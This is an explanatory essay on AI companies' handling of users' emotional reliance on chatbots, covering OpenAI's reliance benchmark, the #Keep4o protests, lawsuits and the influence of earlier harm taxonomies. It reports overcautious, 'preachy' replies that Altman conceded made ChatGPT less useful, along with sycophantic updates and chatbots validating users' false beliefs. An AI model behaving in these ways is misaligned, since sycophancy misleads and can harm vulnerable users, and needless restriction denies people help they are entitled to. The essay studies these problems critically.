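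The new test measures how often a model's replies follow OpenAI's rules about unhealthy dependence, with 1 as a perfect score. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of GPT-5 scores 0.507 and the version released on 3 October scores 0.976. OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to do poorly, and its score doesn't mean that half of its ordinary replies encouraged dependence.

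OpenAI reported two other comparisons. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards on emotional reliance had dropped by about 80% in real use. Clinicians who judged replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. This was the smallest of the reported improvements, though one might have expected it to be the largest, because OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. Differences between the conversations may explain this, but the clinicians' result is a good reason to treat the near-perfect automated score with caution.

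Across all the sensitive subjects, the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. A model that scores 97% is following OpenAI's rules closely, but reasonable experts might still dislike its replies.

In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user says they prefer talking to AIs to talking to real people. The model's reply is kind and presents the model as a supplement to people rather than a replacement. The reply then includes a question about what makes talking to the model easier than talking to people, which invites the user to keep talking to it.

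### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

While OpenAI faced pressure from lawsuits to make ChatGPT safer, many users wanted it to keep a model they loved. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most people when GPT-5 became the default in August 2025. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model to paying users within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

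Lai analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% described a bond with GPT-4o and 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users, so the percentages are a poor guide to ChatGPT users as a whole. Attachment wasn't the only grievance in the posts, as many people were angry that OpenAI had removed their choice of model. A larger study of the movement, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classed about a tenth of posts as concerning users' rights and how companies should govern AI.

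OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that newer models had caught up in the qualities people valued, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't give safety as the reason. Fortune (2026) puts the 0.1% at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The share would have been higher among those who could choose GPT-4o, since OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers.

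The protests also changed the newer models. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings respect users' choices, but the Oxford trial found that a friendlier chatbot increased attachment, so choosing a warmer style may also make users more attached.

Protesters often said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotional scenarios. They ran each scenario five times per model and had a language model score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

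| What they scored | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |
| Keeping suitable boundaries with the user | 9.91 | 9.89 |

The newer model was better at detecting danger but somewhat more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. The differences in empathy and boundaries were not significant. The boundary score is the measure closest to emotional reliance, so there was no evidence in this test that the newer model discouraged reliance more. But both models scored near 10, which left little room for improvement.

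The study has other weaknesses. The Keemans' company, Keido Labs, makes the scoring tool. They tested the models through OpenAI's developer interface, where they may not behave as they do in ChatGPT, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o. A scripted user also can't miss a model it has grown used to. GPT-4o's admirers may have been mourning its familiar manner, which an empathy score wouldn't detect.

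### Laws that require reminders

In October 2025, California's governor signed Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots. New York also has rules, and both states want companies to remind users that chatbots aren't real, according to WUWM, a public radio station in Milwaukee. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) objects that laws limited to companion platforms miss most of the emotional support people get from AI, because it comes from general assistants. The paper proposes that companies warn new users that emotional conversations with AI may reduce their wish for human company, and that they leave such conversations out of measures of engagement. If OpenAI did that, it would no longer count a user's nightly visits for comfort as evidence that ChatGPT was useful.

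Linnea Laestadius, who led the Wisconsin study of Replika, doubts that the reminders will help. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which she and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people who seek out a chatbot for conversation already know what it is. Repeated reminders that their only confidant isn't human could further distress isolated people. This argument isn't based on an experiment, but it agrees with what the Replika users had said about loving something they knew wasn't real.

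OpenAI introduced its break reminders two months before the governor signed the California law, so the law doesn't explain them, though companies sometimes act in anticipation of a law. Character.AI's limit for minors also went much further than a reminder.

### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

The order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI warns about emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card and promises more research |
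| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google |
| October–November 2024 | OpenAI gathers conversations and survey answers for its study |
| March 2025 | OpenAI and MIT publish the study |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the sycophantic update |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI adds break reminders and says it is working on better tests for mental and emotional distress |
| Later in August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI, which announces parental controls |
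| October 2025 | OpenAI introduces the emotional reliance test, and Character.AI restricts minors |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits reach OpenAI |

OpenAI published the study five months before the Raine suit, so the suit can't have prompted it. Garcia's suit is also unlikely to have prompted it, since she sued a different company and OpenAI had promised further research two months before she filed. The suits of November 2025 came too late to have influenced the October post.

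It is harder to tell whether the Raine suit prompted the emotional reliance test, which came about two months later. OpenAI said in September that its work was "already underway", but a company being sued has an obvious interest in saying so. The GPT-5 system card is better evidence, because OpenAI published it with the model earlier in August, before the suit. According to OpenAI, the card already described work on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. But a promise to work on benchmarks needn't lead to a published test within three months, and the lawsuit may have sped it up. OpenAI admitted that it published its 26 August post early because of recent cases.

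The content of the changes is at least as informative as their timing. OpenAI says the guide behind the October test builds on its earlier research. The sycophancy tests were a response to the April failure. The protections for teenagers can't have come from the findings of the OpenAI–MIT study, because OpenAI excluded anyone who reported being under 18, but Garcia and the Raines were suing over the deaths of teenagers. Research probably shaped the test, and litigation and the publicity it brought probably did much more than research did to shape the rules for minors.

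Anthropic made similar changes, although it is not a defendant in any of these suits. By December 2025 it had added a classifier to Claude to detect signs of suicidal thinking, and in 2026 it trained newer models on conversations about relationships after finding that Claude was often sycophantic in them. The lawsuits may still have influenced Anthropic, since its managers could read about the cases against OpenAI.

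All of this evidence comes from what companies chose to announce and when. OpenAI may also have heard from grieving families or their lawyers before anyone sued, so filing dates may not show when the pressure began. Internal emails could settle the question if the pending cases make them public.

### Support that the safeguards may take away

In an October 2025 post quoted by HODL FM, Altman conceded that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems. He defended the restrictions as a precaution while OpenAI dealt with a serious issue. By January 2026, the company was promising fewer "overly cautious or preachy" replies and a version of ChatGPT for adults.

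People who are already attached to a chatbot may have more to lose when it changes. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes an isolated Reddit user who was under stress and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year. An update then made the chatbot colder and more distant. The user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it altogether. Whether this was a success depends on whether the user found anyone else to talk to, though it might look like one in the company's records because a heavily reliant person had stopped using the product.

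Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that to measure the harm chatbots do, researchers have to compare using them with whatever people would otherwise have done. The same applies to a safeguard. If ChatGPT becomes less willing to comfort the woman who quarrels with her sister, she might ring a friend, but she might also sit alone or download a companion app with fewer protections. The accounts of students who credited Replika with keeping them alive suggest that the last two possibilities could matter a great deal.

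OpenAI's October figures don't show which of these outcomes occurred, because they measure the chatbot's replies and not what happened to the people who received them. Tracking the 0.15% over time would help only a little, since OpenAI cautions that later estimates may not be comparable, and someone who leaves for another app would disappear from the count. An experiment would be more informative. OpenAI already tests updates on small groups of users, so it could give a safeguard to some people before others and ask both groups a month later how they were and how often they had seen their friends.

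## How much the companies drew on the earlier taxonomies

Weidinger and colleagues wrote their 2021 taxonomy partly to inform decisions at organisations working on language models. Google DeepMind's researchers drew on it three years later, when they turned to emotional attachment. The two OpenAI–MIT papers don't cite it, and Anthropic's June 2025 study doesn't mention any harm taxonomy. Some of the 2021 taxonomy's ideas probably reached OpenAI anyway, through later papers and through people who knew both groups.

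Researchers who learn from an earlier study may cite it, work with its authors, borrow its concepts or reuse its instruments (tests, labels and questionnaires). These links are easier to find than influence itself, but any of them can give a wrong impression of how much influence there was.

### What the citations were for

DeepMind's use of the earlier taxonomies is the easiest to trace. *All Too Human?*, the 2024 paper on anthropomorphism, cites the 2021 taxonomy when discussing misplaced trust, but relies on the Wisconsin study of Replika on users' guilt. It also sorts harms much as the taxonomy does, by whether anyone has observed them yet.

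Phang and colleagues cite *Mirages* and several later DeepMind papers, including *All Too Human?* and the 2023 paper on evaluation. They leave out the 2021 taxonomy, its 2022 version, *Stochastic Parrots* and DeepMind's long paper on AI assistants from April 2024. They do cite one harm taxonomy devoted to relationships between people and AI, *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (2024), by Renwen Zhang and colleagues. In the main report of the trial, Fang and colleagues cite only two early works on harm from humanlike chatbots among their 84 references, *Mirages* and a similar paper from the same year.

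Fang and colleagues cite the paper on socioaffective alignment for a statistic about how many queries Character.AI handles. They make more use of *Beyond static AI evaluations* (2024), which they cite to support their point that researchers have few ways to assess the harms of long-term use. That gap was one of their reasons for running the trial.

Phang and colleagues mention the 2023 evaluation paper once, in a sentence introducing research on technology and society. They give much more space to socioaffective alignment, in both their introduction and their discussion. But the paper that introduced the concept came out in February 2025, and OpenAI had collected its conversations and survey answers the previous autumn. Unless OpenAI had learned of the concept privately, it used the concept to interpret its study but not to design it.

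### A small circle of researchers

*All Too Human?* has five authors, two of whom, Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, had also co-written the 2021 taxonomy. A third, Verena Rieser, co-wrote *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, *Mirages* and the 2023 evaluation paper. But shared authors don't show that every idea began with the taxonomy. Arianna Manzini, who led DeepMind's 2024 paper on relationships with assistants, had co-written a 2019 study of what young people thought about using chatbots for mental health support.

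Nobody who wrote the OpenAI–MIT papers or Anthropic's study also wrote the 2021 taxonomy, though some had worked with people close to it. *Beyond static AI evaluations* connects researchers involved in all three companies' work. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI wrote it with Lujain Ibrahim, Saffron Huang and Markus Anderljung. Ibrahim then led the multi-turn test, with Weidinger among her co-authors, and Huang co-wrote Anthropic's June 2025 study. The paper's subtitle uses the term "human interaction evaluations", which the DeepMind team had used the year before for tests that include people.

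Phang and colleagues thank Hannah Rose Kirk, who developed the theory of socioaffective alignment with Gabriel. They also thank Myra Cheng. A Myra Cheng at DeepMind and the California Institute of Technology co-wrote the 2021 taxonomy with 22 others, and a Myra Cheng at Stanford led a 2024 paper on humanlike AI that OpenAI cites. If the two are the same person, as seems likely, OpenAI's researchers discussed their study with someone who had helped write the taxonomy. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether she helped plan the study or commented on a finished draft.

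The 2021 taxonomy, in turn, cites workshops on the risks and benefits of language models, which Alex Tamkin and others had described earlier that year. Tamkin later led the work on Clio, which Anthropic used to study emotional conversations.

| Link | Google DeepMind | OpenAI and MIT | Anthropic, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | The 2021 taxonomy, on misplaced trust | Later DeepMind papers, but not the 2021 or 2022 taxonomy | The OpenAI–MIT research, but no harm taxonomy |
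| People | Weidinger, Gabriel and others worked on both the taxonomy and the 2024 papers | No shared authors, but thanks to Kirk and Cheng | No shared authors, but Huang had written with OpenAI's Ahmad |
| Concepts | Anthropomorphism and trust, with attachment added | Anthropomorphism, socioaffective alignment and emotional dependence | Affective use, with dependency as a risk for later study |
| Instruments | A count of humanlike behaviours | Labels from earlier research and red teaming, and scales from psychology | Clio, with categories refined in pilot studies |

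### Borrowed scales and home-made categories

DeepMind and MIT took the concept of emotional dependence from sources other than the taxonomies. Manzini and colleagues took the term from the Wisconsin study, which had taken it from the psychology of couples, and Fang and colleagues also cite the Wisconsin study. The companies' accounts are therefore similar partly because both groups had read the same research on Replika. Shared reading also helps explain the similarities between the 2021 taxonomy and the OpenAI–MIT study on anthropomorphism, since both cite Kim and Sundar's 2012 experiment on humanlike computers.

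All four of the trial's outcome scales came from psychology and neighbouring fields. James Lubben devised the original social network scale in the 1980s for elderly people. To measure emotional dependence, Fang and colleagues took the "craving" part of a scale about human partners and replaced the partner with the chatbot, which produced statements such as "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness."

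This gave Fang and colleagues a tested scale, but it also limited what they could find. None of the statements they list for dependence or problematic use is about feeling that the chatbot has needs the user must meet, so their main outcome scales couldn't detect this feeling. Laestadius and colleagues thought it set attachment to Replika apart, and Fang and colleagues describe it in their introduction and cite the research on it.

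Anthropic developed its categories from data, testing draft definitions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and changing them until its model and human raters agreed more than 80% of the time. It had planned separate categories for psychotherapy and counselling, but merged them because they overlapped. It then justified the final six categories by how many emotionally significant conversations they covered. Anthropic checked its measure of mood on standard collections of film reviews and tweets, and the measure got 92.4% of the reviews right but only 67.6% of the tweets.

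These categories describe what people use Claude for rather than what might go wrong, so a harm taxonomy wouldn't have helped much with them. The absence of one from the study is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic's researchers didn't know the ethics literature.

### Why citations can't settle the question

People stop citing an idea once everyone in a field knows it. By 2024, a researcher at OpenAI could have known that humanlike software invites too much trust without remembering where she had read it. She could also have come across the 2021 argument in *All Too Human?* and cited only that paper. Company posts also cite fewer sources than academic papers do. Anthropic's study mentions the films *Blade Runner* and *Her*, but the researchers had surely read and seen things it doesn't mention.

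A citation can also make earlier work look more influential than it was, since authors often add references after finishing their research, to place it among similar work. Phang and colleagues write that their classifiers are "similar in spirit" to the multi-turn test, but they also call the test "concurrent work", so DeepMind and OpenAI seem to have built similar tools at about the same time.

### Did OpenAI use the taxonomy directly?

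The GPT-4o system card is the best evidence that OpenAI drew directly on the earlier taxonomies. Like the 2021 taxonomy, it describes how a humanlike manner can lead to misplaced trust. OpenAI had its red teamers cover "anthropomorphism risks", so it probably had the concept before it interpreted their farewells to the model. The card also warns of "allocative and representational harms" when the model guesses at things like a speaker's race or intelligence. Those terms are common in harm taxonomies, including the one by Renee Shelby and colleagues, which suggests that someone at OpenAI knew that literature.

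But OpenAI used those terms outside the card's discussion of emotional reliance. The argument about trust is also older than the taxonomy, and OpenAI had already warned about overreliance in the GPT-4 card. The card's main new concern, that people who socialise with a chatbot may need other people less, is closer to Turkle's 2011 book than to anything in the 2021 taxonomy. DeepMind clearly drew directly on the taxonomy, but it is only possible that OpenAI did.

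### The longer route through later papers

The OpenAI–MIT work drew on the earlier taxonomies more indirectly than directly. The researchers cited papers by the taxonomy's authors and sought comments from those authors' colleagues, and one co-author, Ahmad, had called for more studies of people using AI. DeepMind's 2023 paper had already criticized developers for mostly testing models in isolation. The OpenAI–MIT researchers tested a general chatbot with nearly a thousand people, which is much the kind of evaluation both papers had called for.

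If this explanation is right, OpenAI drew more on the earlier researchers' way of studying harm than on their list of harms. The taxonomies contained almost nothing about people who miss a chatbot or neglect their friends for it, but their authors later argued that only studies that followed people over time would reveal such effects.

The trial has a simpler explanation, though. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction had run experiments on people for decades, so the MIT Media Lab had little need for DeepMind to suggest one. Bickmore and Picard's month-long study of Laura, an animated exercise adviser, was an MIT project from 2005, and Phang and colleagues cite it.

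### Discovery through products and users

OpenAI could also have discovered the problem mostly by itself. Advanced voice mode let the company hear people talking affectionately to its own product, which no taxonomy could have done. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in four phases. The first allowed only single exchanges, but in the last, 65 testers talked to the model in real time through the iPhone app, much as customers would. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the voice feature inspired OpenAI's first study of users' emotional wellbeing.

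The MIT researchers had their own interest in emotional reliance and could have reached the trial's questions without DeepMind's taxonomy. In 2024, before the trial, Pat Pataranutaporn co-wrote a magazine article warning of "addictive intelligence". He also worked with Auren Liu and Pattie Maes on a study of loneliness among users of companion chatbots, and all three co-wrote the paper on the trial.

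OpenAI's work was still not entirely independent of the earlier research. A company that had never heard of anthropomorphism might have ignored the testers' fond goodbyes. OpenAI probably noticed them partly because it had asked people to look for such things. Even its classifiers drew on earlier research as well as the red-team conversations.

Without the 2021 taxonomy, DeepMind's 2024 papers would probably have looked quite different. OpenAI would probably have run a similar study, perhaps with less discussion of alignment, because it would still have had a flirtatious voice product, a partner at MIT and a loneliness scale. Anthropic would still have had Clio and OpenAI's results to compare with its own.

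### The trial's challenge to the taxonomies

The taxonomies could have been right about the harms without influencing the companies, which could have found them on their own. In the 2021 account, a humanlike chatbot leads people to attribute human qualities to it, and they then trust it too much and share more with it.

Some experimental evidence supports the beginning of this account. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that short videos presenting chatbots as companions could change people's beliefs about whether chatbots have mental capacities such as emotions. The videos also affected people's reliance on chatbots, but only to some extent. Forming a belief after a short video is still far from being unable to settle without ChatGPT.

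Fang and colleagues concluded in the first version of their paper that their findings "challenge prior assumptions" linking humanlike design to emotional engagement. They cited *Mirages* and the similar 2023 paper as examples of those assumptions. In their trial, people who typed had more emotional conversations and disclosed more about themselves than people who spoke, even though a voice seems more human than text.

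This challenge is weaker than it seems, because the typed chatbot was humanlike in other ways. The researchers left it with ChatGPT's usual personality but gave each voice its own instructions. Using classifiers, they found empathy in about 47% of the typed chatbot's messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. If sympathetic words matter more than a human sound, the typed chatbot may have been the most humanlike of the three. People may also have disclosed more in writing because others could overhear them speak, as Fang and colleagues suggest.

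Comparing the two voices comes closer to testing the taxonomy, and the results were mixed. People shared more facts and thoughts with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, as the 2021 account would predict, but they expressed about the same amount of feeling to both. According to the revised paper, none of the conditions significantly affected loneliness, social contact, dependence or problematic use. In the later Oxford trial, the more relationship-seeking versions did increase attachment. Together, the two trials suggest that not every humanlike feature makes people dependent, though some may.

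The trial also offers some support for the taxonomy's emphasis on trust, since people who trusted ChatGPT more tended to be more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers measured trust at the end too, so participants may have come to trust ChatGPT because they already depended on it.

Weidinger and her co-authors had anticipated some of these limits. They excluded models that combine language with other media, such as images, because those needed separate assessments. GPT-4o, which handles text, sound and images together, was such a model. They also expected to miss risks that take time to become visible, as emotional reliance does.

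### Grief over a retired model

The early taxonomies didn't include the grief people might feel when a company retired a chatbot. They covered harms from what a chatbot does while people use it, so its disappearance would have seemed more like a remedy than a danger. Replika's users had shown in 2020 that losing features they relied on could hurt them, when the company moved those features behind a paywall. DeepMind's researchers addressed the problem in 2024, arguing that a company has obligations to people who depend on its assistant.

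Before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from most accounts in August 2025, it had its own evidence that changes to ChatGPT could distress users. In its November 2024 survey, both heavy users of voice mode and a random sample of its users seemed sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and the heavy users reported slightly more distress. OpenAI's researchers had also written a classifier to detect users' distress when the chatbot was unavailable. The survey and classifier were better guides than the taxonomies to how users would protest the removal, but the company was apparently still surprised, since it restored the model within days.

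The survey probably understated what some people would lose. Lai describes a user whose companion, Rui, existed only in conversations with GPT-4o. Another user compared using the new model to meeting a new person. For such users, a change of model could feel more like a friend's death than an altered voice.

### False beliefs that the user brings

The taxonomies covered chatbots that mislead people, but in those entries the false information came from the model. A person with a delusion may supply the false belief, and the chatbot may do harm by agreeing with it for weeks. A test that asks a model factual questions could easily miss this. The closest early warning was in *All Too Human?*, which listed as a hypothetical harm flattering assistants that confirm what people already believe.

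Reliable tests for this were slow to appear. Anthropic left delusions out of its June 2025 study, calling them a critical area for separate research. The multi-turn test did measure a related behaviour, validating the user. Validation and saying "I" were the only behaviours it counted that appeared in more than half of the messages from all four models, including GPT-4o. Relationship-building behaviours such as validation were the most common type overall.

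DeepMind's 2022 paper had proposed filtering out a chatbot's references to itself. Such a filter might have removed the "I" but left the validation, which could matter more to someone with a delusion. However, therapists often validate someone's feelings without endorsing a false belief, so the high counts don't show that any of these models encouraged delusions.

### Predictions that no result could refute

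Other parts of the taxonomies were too vague to test. The 2021 text doesn't specify how humanlike a chatbot has to be before people trust it too much, how long this takes, or how many people it affects. If a four-week trial finds no harm, a defender can say that four weeks was too short, that the voice was the wrong feature to test, or that the harm affected too few people to show up in the average. All three explanations may be true, but a defender with enough of them could dismiss any result that counted against the taxonomy.

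A more useful prediction would be that, after three months of use, people whose chatbot says it misses them will find a week without it harder than people whose chatbot doesn't say this. Researchers could test that, and if it proved true, a company could stop its chatbot from saying it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies, describes how the design and marketing of chatbots can encourage people to treat them as social partners. The review presents this as a conceptual analysis, not as a set of experimentally established predictors of dependence. It describes who is at risk in more detail than the 2021 taxonomy, naming people whose reliance is intense or exclusive and people with no one else to turn to.

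### Who gets the credit

In *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* (2024), Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues called humanlike behaviour in AI systems "prevalent yet understudied" and asked for better tools to measure it and to reduce it where it is undesirable. They did not complain that companies had used ethics research without acknowledging it. Five months later, OpenAI published its classifier prompts for anyone to use, which met at least part of the researchers' request.

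Near the start of their paper, Phang and colleagues cite Cheng's paper as recent AI safety work that "has begun to raise issues" about personable systems. This makes the concern sound newer than it was. They later cite research on the subject from the 1990s and 2000s, so the phrase looks more like loose wording than an attempt to claim the idea.

Researchers outside the companies now cite the companies' work in turn. The 2026 review illustrates emotional attachment with both the remarks OpenAI heard while testing GPT-4o and the Wisconsin team's 582 Reddit posts. The posts are much stronger evidence because the people who wrote them described how the attachment had affected them, while OpenAI's testers had only said goodbye to the model.

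The Wisconsin team has the best claim to more credit. In June 2025, Anthropic described emotional dependency as "a theorized risk" of using AI for emotional needs. More than two years earlier, Laestadius and colleagues had published accounts from people who felt unable to leave Replika even though it was hurting them. Those accounts couldn't show how common the problem was or whether Claude caused it, but they were evidence that some chatbot users had experienced it.
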